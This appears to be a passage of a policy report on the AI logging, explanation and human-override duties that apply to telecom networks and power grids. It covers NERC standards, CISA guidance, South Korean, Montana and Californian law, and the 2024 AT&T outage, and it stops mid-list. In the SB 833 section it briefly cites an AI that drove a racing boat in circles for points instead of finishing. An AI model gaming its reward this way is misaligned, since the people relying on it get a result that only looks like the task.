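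In October 2025 the FCC proposed that carriers using analytics to block calls must consider whether a call came from abroad. Many illegal robocalls come from abroad, but so do legitimate calls, such as those from an American company's support centre in Manila. Foreign origin would be one factor and not a reason to block by itself, so the proposal's effect would depend on how much weight each carrier gave that factor. The same notice includes call-blocking rules among the requirements that the FCC might simplify or remove as outdated.

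The July 2026 text in the eCFR did not contain the foreign-origin requirement but kept the duties on notice, complaints and human oversight. In November, Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* reported further robocall rules on which internet phone companies can obtain American numbers directly.

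## Electricity grids and industrial control systems

The binding rules for the North American power grid put certified people in charge and require companies to test and account for their automatic equipment, but they do not mention AI. A grid operator may reject anything a computer recommends, but the rules do not generally require a record of the recommendation or the reasons behind it. Security agencies have published non-binding advice that would fill part of this gap.

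NERC writes the reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, approves them for the United States. The standards cover the high-voltage network and the larger power stations connected to it, not the local lines that serve homes. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). NERC says its role comes from section 215 of the Federal Power Act and its certification by FERC in 2006.

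### Who may give orders on the grid

Four standards establish the chain of command:

- PER-003 requires companies to staff their real-time control positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate.
- TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, the company that runs part of the high-voltage network, to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions.
- IRO-001 gives a similar duty to reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions and can instruct transmission operators.
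- COM-002 requires companies to have staff repeat spoken instructions back, so that the sender can correct a misunderstanding.

A power station operator must follow any operating instruction it receives unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If it cannot comply for one of these reasons, it must tell the sender.

NERC's glossary defines an operating instruction as "a command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. The definition excludes discussion of possible options. The glossary also defines a system operator as an individual, so a company cannot fill a certified position with software.

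Machine learning already supports some grid operators. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes tools that give operators real-time insights and recommendations. Under NERC's definitions, such a recommendation is only an option. If software recommends cutting 100 megawatts of demand in one district, the operator can do so, choose another district or start a reserve generator. If she follows the recommendation, she is the one issuing the command, and her company is responsible for it.

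Software may also act without the operator. For decades, automatic generation control has adjusted the output of power stations every few seconds to match demand. TOP-001 does not prohibit such automation, because it requires a reliable result and largely leaves the method to the company. The operator may stop the software if it makes the grid unsafe, and her company could violate the standard if she does nothing. Unlike the EU AI Act, which requires a stop button for high-risk systems, TOP-001 does not require the supplier to provide one.

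Under a literal reading of the glossary, operating personnel have not issued a command that software sends by itself. If a grid company's software sends such a command to another company's power station, the power station probably has no duty to obey it under TOP-001. The grid company would need a contract or market rules that oblige the power station to respond, or a person to issue the instruction.

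The weak point of PER-003 is that it relies on a certificate, which shows that operators are competent but not that they are paying attention. An operator who accepts 200 recommendations a shift without checking them still complies.

TOP-001 requires companies to keep operator logs and voice recordings for at least 90 days. These records can show who ordered a disconnection and when, but they will contain the software's recommendation only if someone mentioned it.

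### How engineers account for a relay

Protection relays act too fast for a person to approve each action. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. On a high-voltage line in North America, the relay and breaker together typically take three to five cycles of the alternating current, or 50 to 83 milliseconds, which is less time than a person needs to react to an alarm.

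Engineers therefore decide in advance when the relay should trip, and check afterwards whether it did. Some backup relays wait briefly so that a relay closer to the fault can act first. One widely used formula for the delay, from the international standard IEC 60255, is:

t = k × 0.14 ÷ ((I ÷ S)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the delay in seconds, I is the measured current, S is the current above which the relay starts timing, and k is a multiplier the engineer chooses. With k at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1.0 second at twice S and after about 0.3 seconds at ten times S. If it took two seconds at ten times S, an investigator would know something was wrong without asking the manufacturer.

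NERC's protection standards follow the relay from its settings to the correction of its errors.

| Stage | Standard | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | PRC-027 | Review new settings and coordinate them with neighbouring companies |
| Testing | PRC-005 | Test relays at least every 6 years, or every 12 if they monitor themselves well enough |
| Recording | PRC-002 | At selected sites, record breaker positions and fault currents, with clocks accurate to 2 milliseconds |
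| Analysis | PRC-004 | Determine within 120 days of a trip whether the protection system malfunctioned |
| Correction | PRC-004 | Within 60 days of finding the cause, plan a correction or explain why none is possible or useful |

The recorders keep data for only ten days unless someone retrieves it, so the company has to start investigating quickly even though it has 120 days to finish.

NERC counts both unnecessary trips and failures to trip as misoperations. If a relay fails to respond to a fault and an engineer has to open the breaker by hand, the company must investigate that too. This kind of error might not appear in a log that records only alarms.

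PRC-012 applies a similar approach to remedial action schemes, automatic systems that respond to predetermined conditions on the grid. Such a scheme might shut down a generator when two particular lines fail, because the remaining lines could not carry its output. The reliability coordinator reviews the design before the scheme goes into service, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems the coordinator identifies. After each operation, or failure to operate when expected, the owner must take part in an analysis within 120 days.

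None of these standards requires a person to approve a trip or be able to cancel it in time, but they do make someone answerable for every trip. This accountability achieves more than a nominal override would, because trips happen too quickly for a person to intervene.

### Where a learning system breaks the model

If a company replaced the relay's formula with a neural network trained on ten years of fault recordings, the network might detect faults that the formula misses, especially near solar farms, whose inverters supply less fault current than traditional generators. But several of the checks would no longer work as intended.

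An engineer can review the values of k and S and send them to a neighbouring company. A neural network may have 50,000 learned values, none of which means much by itself, so a reviewer can only test it on examples. It may still behave differently in untested situations.

A neural network also makes it harder to analyse a trip afterwards. When a relay uses a formula, the company can compare what the relay did with what the formula required. With a neural network, the company needs another definition of correct behaviour, such as "trip for every fault on this line and for nothing else". That definition can show whether the network acted correctly in clear cases, but it does not explain why the network made a mistake.

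Testing every six years assumes that the device stays the same between tests. If its neural network keeps learning, the company will soon be using a version it hasn't tested. Freezing the model prevents this, but its accuracy can still fall as the grid changes. Conventional settings also become outdated, which is why PRC-027 requires companies to recheck fault currents or settings at least every six years. But an engineer can calculate how a new solar farm will affect a formula, whereas she may have to test a neural network to find out how the farm affects it.

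Corrections to a neural network are also less predictable. Engineers can calculate how much less sensitive a relay becomes when they raise S, but retraining a network to fix one error may change its response to faults it used to handle correctly, so the company has to repeat all the tests.

The recorders and deadlines would still be useful. A frozen model with one narrow task, an extensive set of test cases and a conventional relay as backup could fit much of the existing approach. To fit, a model that changes its own behaviour during operation would need at least a new assessment after each significant change.

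NERC's definition of a protection system covers relays that respond to electrical quantities, along with their sensors, wiring and power supply. An AI tool that opens breakers through the ordinary control system may fall outside this definition, and PRC-004 would then not require companies to analyze the tool's mistakes. The tool might count as a remedial action scheme, but a company could argue that learned patterns are not "predetermined" conditions. NERC could close this gap by basing the duty to investigate on what the software does to the grid.

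### Security logs, audits and penalties

NERC's critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards require more extensive digital records. They classify the grid's computer systems as high, medium or low impact, and most logging requirements apply only to high- and medium-impact systems.

| Standard | What the company records or monitors | Main time limit |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-007 | Logins, failed access attempts and malicious code | Keep logs for 90 days for high-impact systems and medium-impact control centres |
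| CIP-008 | Cybersecurity incidents | Report within one hour of deciding that an incident is reportable |
| CIP-010 | Software versions, open ports, security patches and authorised changes | Check high-impact systems for changes at least every 35 days |
| CIP-015 | Unusual traffic inside the protected network | From October 2028 for control centres, and October 2030 for other covered systems |

CIP-015 addresses intruders who are already inside the network, where equipment at the boundary may not detect them. Companies must collect data on connections and devices, detect anomalies and evaluate them. They must keep data about an anomaly at least until they have finished dealing with it, and protect the data against unauthorised deletion or changes. The standard sets no such retention period for ordinary traffic data, although an investigator may later discover that it was important.

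CIP-007's 90-day log retention period is about half the AI Act's six-month minimum. Like the European security rules, CIP-007 does not require a record of the forecast behind an AI tool's decision.

CIP-010 is more useful because it can show which software version was running. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier's model update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the baseline configuration that CIP-010 requires. This could happen if the model runs on the supplier's servers and the program in the control room stays the same. Ampyx sells compliance advice and has an interest in finding such gaps, but this one follows from what CIP-010 requires companies to record.

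Many systems face even fewer duties. In a roadmap for the CIP standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing was outside high- and medium-impact coverage. Small solar and wind sites and outside service companies account for a growing share of this technology. CIP-003-9, which took effect on 1 April 2026 according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter March 2026* (2026), adds controls on suppliers' remote access to low-impact systems. These controls help keep intruders out, but they do not log an AI tool's decisions.

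Regional bodies such as ReliabilityFirst audit companies for NERC, including transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, which they audit at least every three years. Companies must normally keep evidence of compliance with the CIP standards for three calendar years, much longer than they must keep the logs. At an audit, a company may therefore be able to prove that it had a working log system two years ago, but not what happened on a particular day at that time.

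The maximum penalty in the United States is more than $1.5 million per violation per day. In 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with one company over 127 violations of the CIP standards.

### The EU's electricity cybersecurity code

The EU has a separate network code for cybersecurity in cross-border electricity, Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1366, which entered into force in June 2024. National authorities identify "high-impact" and "critical-impact" companies by how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt electricity flows between countries. Both groups must apply minimum security controls, and critical-impact companies must also apply advanced ones. Part of the code takes effect in stages because Europe's associations of grid companies draft the details using risk assessments.

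The companies must collect security logs from the relevant systems and monitor them for attacks. They must also share information about a reportable cyberattack with the authorities within four hours of learning that it is reportable. This duty does not apply if an AI tool disconnects a line because of a bad forecast, unlike the 24-hour warning under NIS2.

The code is binding, but the logs it requires, like those under NIS2, are meant to reveal attacks rather than explain decisions. The AI Act's logging duty will also apply to high-risk systems from December 2027.

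### What NERC and FERC have said about AI

NERC told the US Department of Energy that AI can support the operation, planning, regulation and security of the grid, according to Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*. NERC also promised to identify and monitor the risks, including higher electricity demand and a possible need for stronger cybersecurity. These general comments create no duties for control rooms.

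FERC's most important recent order on AI concerns the electricity AI consumes. On 16 July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file by 31 December one or more mandatory standards for "computational loads", such as AI data centres and cryptocurrency mines. According to POWER, FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, warned that these loads can change their demand almost instantly and make voltage unstable. The order does not regulate AI that advises grid operators or controls equipment.

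NERC has seen large loads drop or oscillate within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects* (2026). NERC also expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of new data centres, as ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) reports. As demand grows and changes this quickly, the grid will need more automatic control, but the existing rules for human operators contain little about how machine-learning software should provide it.

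NERC's May 2026 guideline on large loads is voluntary, even for companies that must obey NERC's standards. Two months later, FERC ordered NERC to write standards for large loads, but data centre owners will have duties under them only once FERC has approved them and they have taken effect.

Work on assessing AI in grid operations is still voluntary. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has started an initiative called SAFERai.power to help companies assess AI systems before using them. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* reports that the initiative will produce templates for documenting evidence, an open-source assessment tool, and a risk framework covering failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. NERC is a founding member, along with grid companies and AI suppliers such as Microsoft and NVIDIA. Common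 templates could help auditors compare products, but suppliers that help write them have an interest in keeping them easy to complete.

### The security agencies' advice on AI

The most detailed official advice on AI in industrial control is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in December 2025. It covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents in all kinds of critical infrastructure. According to its disclaimer, all action under it is voluntary.

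The agencies divide AI tools by how directly the tools affect equipment. If a tool only recommends maintenance, they advise companies to put its advice through the existing process for approving changes. They urge more caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can grow before an operator notices it. They say companies should limit such control unless a person takes part in the decision (a "human in the loop"), and should create points at which a person must intervene. A safety threshold or a reading from an independent sensor can trigger the intervention.

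An AI system in a water plant could adjust pumps within a narrow pressure range but need approval to go beyond it. A safety check with its own pressure gauge should enforce the limit, because if the check and the AI system rely on the same faulty sensor, neither will detect the problem.

The agencies are firmer about large language models, which can invent plausible but false information. Their guidance says these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, but allows for their use in business systems, for instance to analyse data exported from the plant.

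Human review also depends on whether people can trust the alarms. The guidance advises companies to compare how often false alarms and real problems occur. Suppose that software checks power lines a million times, and a dangerous overload is present in 100 of those checks. The software detects 98 of the overloads and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of the other checks, which adds about 1,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 11 is then real, even though the software's detection and false-alarm rates look very good on their own. An operator may begin to dismiss the alarms, including the real ones.

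The agencies advise companies to set performance thresholds below which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to explain in their emergency procedures how to bypass or replace the AI system. They warn that people who rely on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so staff need to practise those skills. They also suggest training staff to check the system's output against other sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

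CISA and its partners go further on logging than the CIP standards do. They recommend recording the inputs and outputs of AI components, with timestamps, so that companies can trace decisions for compliance and investigations. They also recommend giving the AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. An investigator could then see that the software changed a setting, rather than the engineer whose account it might otherwise share.

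The guidance sets no retention period, and its example of an audit trail does not specifically mention the model version. It also acknowledges that AI decisions can be hard to explain and that nobody yet knows whether existing explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Engineers could still repeat a decision in a test environment if they had a complete record of inputs and outputs and had kept the same version of the model.

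The table compares this advice with the binding North American grid rules.

| Situation | Binding NERC standards | Voluntary advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends an action | A certified operator can accept or reject it | Use the existing approval process for changes |
| AI controls equipment | The company must keep the grid reliable | Limit control without a human in the loop |
| AI fails | Plans for losing a control centre (EOP-008), but not specifically for a failed model | Return to conventional automation or manual control |
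| Someone investigates a decision | Operator logs and security logs for 90 days | Inputs, outputs, times and a separate AI identity |
| The supplier changes the model | A record if the CIP-010 baseline changes | Monitor for changes in behaviour, and have the supplier report problems it finds |

A grid company can make much of the voluntary advice binding on its supplier by writing it into the purchasing contract. The agencies recommend contracts that require the supplier to disclose every AI feature and let the operator switch these features on or off. The company could also require the supplier to give notice of each model update and provide access to earlier versions. CIP-010 does not guarantee either when the model runs on the supplier's servers.

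## AI laws outside the EU that cover critical infrastructure

Telecom laws around the world rarely mention AI. The few AI laws outside the EU that cover critical infrastructure leave out much of the software that runs telecom networks. South Korea's broad AI law has been in force since January 2026. Montana requires little more than a written policy, and California's legislature did not pass a stricter bill.

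### A study of ten countries

In a 2025 study, Agarwal and colleagues cover China, the United States, India, Japan, Indonesia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, Nigeria and Australia. They chose these countries for their global significance and technological maturity, and to include different regions and legal traditions. The sample includes the world's three largest mobile markets but not South Korea.

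A review of telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI rules in several countries found that telecom law contained very few provisions on AI failures, transparency, explainability, automated decisions, incident reporting or accountability. Japan's Telecommunications Business Act has regulated cookies and similar technologies since 2023, but gives carriers no duties specific to AI. Indonesia's telecom law prohibits unauthorised manipulation of networks but does not explicitly cover incidents that involve AI. China requires companies to report a major data security incident within two hours, but has no dedicated procedure for reporting AI failures in telecom networks.

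This method can overstate the gaps, because laws such as the UK's telecom security rules can cover an AI failure without mentioning AI.

The lead author, Avinash Agarwal, works for India's Department of Telecommunications, so he knows the Indian rules well but is not an independent judge of them. He and his co-author, Manisha Nene, have also proposed a standard format for AI incident databases, which gives them an interest in finding that incident reporting is inadequate. Parts of the study are also out of date. It describes Japan's AI bill as pending, but parliament passed it in May 2025.

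### The main rules compared

| Rules | Who is covered | Log | Explain | Override | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies that offer high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures, for five years | Yes | Yes, through human supervision | Corrective orders, and fines of up to 30 million won |
| Montana, Right to Compute Act | Users of "critical" AI that controls infrastructure | No | No | No | None |
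| California, SB 833 (**not enacted**) | State agencies responsible for infrastructure | No | No | Yes, by prior approval or periodic review | None in the last version |
| India, telecom and cybersecurity rules | Telecom companies and other organisations | System logs, for 180 days | No | No | None specific to AI |
| China, cybersecurity and data protection laws | Network operators and companies that process personal data | Network logs, for at least six months | Yes, for major decisions about a person | A person can refuse a fully automated decision | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for data protection violations |

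Only the South Korean and Montana laws place AI-specific duties on private infrastructure. The Indian and Chinese logging rules are security rules like Europe's, so they do not require a record of why software made a decision.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The South Korean law reserves its main safety duties for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed area. The areas include energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Telecom networks are not listed, although the government can add areas by decree.

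According to the law firm BKL, the government's guidelines set out a two-step test that considers the area of use and then the level of impact. Digital Policy Alert reports that the science ministry revised the guidelines on 29 January 2026, a week after releasing them.

South Korea's test for high-impact AI could cover systems that fall outside the EU's high-risk class. For example, software that optimises power flows has no safety function under the European Commission's draft guidelines, but it could still be high-impact in South Korea if a fault would put people in danger. The Korean list also includes nuclear facilities, which the EU leaves to other laws.

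The duties apply to companies that develop AI and to those that offer products or services built on another company's AI. They do not apply to "users", who only receive such products or services (Shin & Kim, *AI Basic Act Update*, 2026). A grid company that buys overload software for its own control room sells electricity, not AI, so it may be a user with no duties under the Act. The EU would treat the same company as a deployer and require it to assign trained people to oversee the software.

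A company that offers high-impact AI must:

- run a risk management plan;
- prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the system's results;
- protect users;
- have people manage and supervise the system;
- keep documents showing that it took these measures for five years.

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, the explanation of a result must include the criteria behind it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025). Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) says the supervision duty requires a mechanism for human intervention, so a supervisor who can only watch would not satisfy it.

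Like the EU's ten-year rule for technical documentation, the five-year rule does not cover records of individual decisions.

The company must also publish the main points of its plans, with the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. It may leave out trade secrets. Publishing the names makes it easier to hold someone responsible, but could also help an attacker impersonate or pressure a supervisor at an energy company.

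Enforcement is weak so far. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), compared with €15 million or more under the EU AI Act. A company can be fined, for example, for failing to tell users that a product relies on high-impact AI. If a company breaches the safety duties, the ministry can order it to correct the problem. The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

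Before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, civil society groups called its regulation "virtually non-existent", partly because they considered the high-risk definition too narrow. Industry representatives said the law would harm competitiveness, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports. The fines are small enough that the industry's complaint is hard to accept, at least for large vendors.

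Amendments due to take effect on 21 July 2026 cover matters such as public-sector use of AI and the needs of people who have difficulty using it, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026).

### How Montana dropped its shutdown duty

As introduced, the bill that became Montana's law, *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), would have required anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable that control and return it to people within a reasonable time. Each year, they would also have had to review and test a plan for running the facility without AI. They would have had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt, a problem that Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses only with the words "safe state".

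The governor signed a much weaker version on 16 April 2025. The final text does not require shutdowns, although Montana Free Press' bill tracker page, *Senate Bill 212* (2025), still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns". Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the company only has to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It may do this after it starts using the system, and the Act sets no deadline. A plan prepared under federal requirements is also enough.

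Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) lists power lines, substations, telephone switching offices, and wireless and broadband equipment as critical infrastructure. However, the Montana Act's definition of critical AI excludes networking, robocall filtering, fraud prevention, firewalls and other cybersecurity tools. The Act therefore covers a mobile operator's equipment but probably not most of the AI that runs on it.

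The Act may also not cover grid software. It treats AI as critical only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it does not define. In other American AI legislation, the term usually refers to decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. If it has the same meaning here, software that disconnects a power line would not count, and the infrastructure duty would apply to almost nothing. A court might therefore prefer a wider reading.

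The Act's main purpose is to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions. Any state or local restriction that infringes on property or free expression must be "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. As introduced, the bill listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest. The final Act lists the risk management policy instead, so a city that required a shutdown mechanism could find the rule harder to defend in court.

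### California's SB 833

SB 833, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required a person to approve an AI system's proposed actions before they took effect. The bill never became law, and its main requirement changed considerably during 2025.

1. **February.** The bill only declared an intention to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight.
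2. **March.** State agencies in charge of critical infrastructure would have to monitor AI in real time and approve every plan or action beforehand. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833* (2025), which compares these two versions, shows an exemption for existing systems that would become unstable if they had to wait for a person.
3. **Early July.** The bill also contained a duty to report AI failures, which applied to "any entity" whose conduct could materially affect critical infrastructure. The most urgent reports were due within four hours.
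4. **17 July.** McNerney removed the reporting duty and replaced the March exemption. If prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", an agency would have to review the system's actions periodically instead.

Under the March exemption, some systems needed neither monitoring nor approval. The July version, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025), kept real-time monitoring for every system but allowed any system, old or new, to act without prior approval. This made the bill workable for software that makes thousands of decisions an hour. However, the agency's own oversight staff would decide what was disruptive, and the bill did not specify how often periodic reviews had to happen.

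Removing the reporting duty also removed the most useful records. A report would have had to include the software's version number, the circumstances that led to the failure, and the state of human oversight at the time. The penalty for a late report was small, though, at no more than $500 a week.

Each agency would have had to appoint at least one employee to oversee its AI systems. The employee would have had to take annual training in AI safety, set up the monitoring and approval process, and assess the systems once a year for performance, compliance and risks, including any that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. The compliance assessment would have covered the employee's own oversight. The state's Department of Technology would have received a summary.

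The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, sets out the arguments for the bill. McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to overseeing AI in critical infrastructure, which led to inconsistent safety practices. Oakland Privacy, a supporter, said a serious failure would cost far more than the oversight. The committee added examples of AI that pursued a goal in unintended ways, such as a program that drove a racing boat in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. Such cases are a reason for caution, but they do not show how often software for power grids or traffic lights makes comparable mistakes.

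Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the reporting duty. They warned that the state might fail to protect confidential information, or might publish incident details before anyone had established the facts. They also found it unclear who would have to report. The committee concluded that removing the duty seemed to have met their main concern, so they objected mainly to reporting failures and much less to human approval.

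SB 833 would have covered only AI that state agencies themselves used. It would therefore have excluded two of the committee's examples, fault detection by private telecom companies and wildfire prevention by private utilities. The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's high-voltage grid, might not have counted as a state agency because it is a nonprofit corporation. The state transport department's adaptive traffic signals are a clearer example of what the bill would have covered.

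Nobody knew how many systems the bill would affect. None of the 198 agencies and other public bodies that answered a state survey reported using a high-risk automated decision system. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the wide use of AI in California's infrastructure. The discrepancy may arise partly because the survey asked about decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as access to housing or credit, and software that times traffic lights does not make such decisions.

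Cost was a more serious obstacle. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025) estimated that agencies might have to spend tens of millions of dollars a year in total. The Office of Emergency Services expected to spend $4.6 million in the first year, including the cost of six full-time employees. The state's firefighting department said people already oversaw its AI tools, but it could not estimate what this cost.

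The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37 to 0, and the privacy committee approved it by 15 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025). The appropriations committee then held the bill back at a hearing on 13 August 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025). The two-year legislative session ended in November, so a new attempt would need a new bill.

McNerney had already introduced SB 1011 in February 2026, which would have required human oversight of AI in electricity and gas utilities (DiFeliciantonio, *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*, 2026). Utilities would have needed a safety plan and a trial in a staging environment before using a high-risk system in live operation. They would also have had to report incidents within 24 hours (GovBuddy, *SB 1011*, 2026). The bill would have covered the private companies that SB 833 left out, but the Senate moved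 it to the inactive file at McNerney's request on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

### India and China

India has no general AI law. Its Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government designate any telecom network as critical and set security standards for it, which could eventually cover AI. Under rules from 2024, telecom companies must report a security incident within six hours and provide details within 24 hours. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these rules do not yet address AI failures outside conventional cybersecurity. If an operator's software shuts down 200 mobile cells because of a bad traffic forecast, the operator may therefore have no duty to report the shutdown under these rules, although it would have to if an attacker had caused it.

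A 2022 direction from India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, requires companies to keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days. India's data protection law gives customers no general right to an explanation of automated decisions.

The country's other AI measures for telecoms are voluntary or only proposals. In July 2023 the telecom regulator recommended a framework in which duties would depend on risk. That year the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's technical arm, published a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. An operator could use it to check a credit-scoring model for bias, but it does not specify what to log when software changes an antenna setting.

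China has several binding laws that affect automated decisions. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, the same minimum as the EU AI Act. The Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights, and refuse such a decision if software made it alone. Customers could plausibly use these rights if a fraud system suspended their phone line, but the rights do not cover a decision about a mobile cell.

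China's rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to register certain algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules apply to online services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, and a control loop in a radio network does neither.

### Why the laws cover different operators

The laws differ partly because they have different purposes. South Korea wanted one law to promote the AI industry and address its risks, so the law's duties apply to AI products across many sectors. India and China designed their network rules for security, so they apply to telecom operators whether or not they use AI. Montana wanted to limit regulation, and its infrastructure clause is an exception.

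Political opposition also narrowed SB 833. A state can tell its own agencies how to use AI without imposing costs on private companies. The reporting duty would have applied more widely, but it attracted most of the opposition and McNerney dropped it. This made the bill easier to support but left most of California's telephone and electricity networks uncovered.

American states also share regulation of these sectors with two federal agencies, the FCC and FERC. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, states may make their own rules on the reliability of electricity supply only if those rules are consistent with the federal standards. A state that required a person to approve every automatic change on the high-voltage grid could therefore face a legal challenge.

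### Federal attempts to displace state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to limit state AI laws in general. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with the same general aim. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. It also asked the FCC to consider a federal standard for AI model reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so its effect depends on the courts, the agencies' existing powers, and Congress.

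The order also called for a proposed federal law that would override state AI laws but leave states free to regulate their own governments' use of AI. A future version of SB 833 would probably fit within that exception. A bill like SB 1011 would be more likely to be overridden because it regulates private utilities. Montana's law is an unlikely target because it restricts regulation and already accepts federal plans in place of its own requirement.

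## What outages and studies show about compliance

The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply, and South Korea's law is still in its grace period, so there is no record of compliance to study. The best available evidence comes from investigations of large outages and from experiments on people who check a machine's output.

Three outages in 2024 and 2025 cut off AT&T's mobile customers, emergency callers on the Australian network Optus, and users of Amazon's cloud. None of the published accounts mentions AI, but the outages are still useful tests of logging and override because people had to find out what had happened in the network and then reverse it.

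### AT&T, February 2024

At 2.42 a.m. Central time on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a piece of equipment to the company's live mobile network during routine maintenance. A colleague had misconfigured it. Other equipment passed the error on, and three minutes later an automatic safeguard called "protect mode" disconnected every device from the network, according to the FCC's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

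Protect mode kept the fault from spreading to other systems, as AT&T had intended, but it also cut off voice calls and 5G data for all of AT&T's mobile users. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to 911. Protect mode put users in danger because phones that connected to an AT&T mast could not reach 911, though those that connected to a rival's mast still could.

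Engineers took almost two hours to remove the faulty equipment. Millions of phones then tried to register again at the same time and overwhelmed the registration system. Staff restarted some systems and closed off others, but registrations did not return to normal until 12.30 p.m., and some 911 calls failed throughout the afternoon. The FCC found that AT&T had not prepared for this congestion, although any exit from protect mode was likely to cause it.

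AT&T's procedures required a second person to review the configuration, but nobody did, and nothing prevented the employee from loading it without approval. AT&T has since begun blocking maintenance work until the review is confirmed. This is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction because staff cannot skip it by mistake.

The investigation also shows a weakness in the records, or at least in what the public can learn from them. The FCC examined AT&T's outage reports and written answers and interviewed its staff. Yet in its report five months after the outage, the FCC criticised AT&T's post-installation checks only "to the extent that testing was performed". This leaves open whether AT&T did any testing, which a single log entry could settle. The FCC may have known more than it published, since it treats outage reports as confidential.

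The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network for American emergency services, which AT&T runs under a government contract. The contract requires the network to be available 99.99% of the time, according to *Management Alert*, a memorandum from the Commerce Department's inspector general. Measured over a year, that allows about 53 minutes of downtime. FirstNet's infrastructure was down for 135 minutes, and AT&T sent its first notice to FirstNet customers 53 minutes after restoring it.

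The missing review and inadequate tests broke AT&T's internal rules and departed from industry best practices, but the FCC did not accuse the company of breaking a law on logging or human oversight. In a notice to the industry that November, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement* (2024), the FCC said that such best practices could probably have prevented the outage and reminded companies to adopt them.

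The FCC referred the case to its enforcement staff for possible violations of the rules on outage reporting and 911 calls. The referral had not led to a penalty by August 2024, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC settles network outage issues with AT&T, Altice*. AT&T settled with the FCC that month over a different 911 outage, in August 2023 (*In the Matter of AT&T Enterprises, LLC*, 2024).

### Optus, September 2025

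The Optus failure lasted longer because almost nobody noticed it. Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers at Nokia, which runs network operations for Optus, prepared to upgrade a firewall in South Australia. They locked a call gateway without first diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls soon moved to other gateways automatically, but most calls to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, did not.

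Optus's board commissioned a review by Kerry Schott, a former director of Australia's national broadband company. TelSoc, an Australian telecom society, reproduces detailed reports on it from the trade newsletter CommsDay. The review traced the error through several checks that should have caught it:

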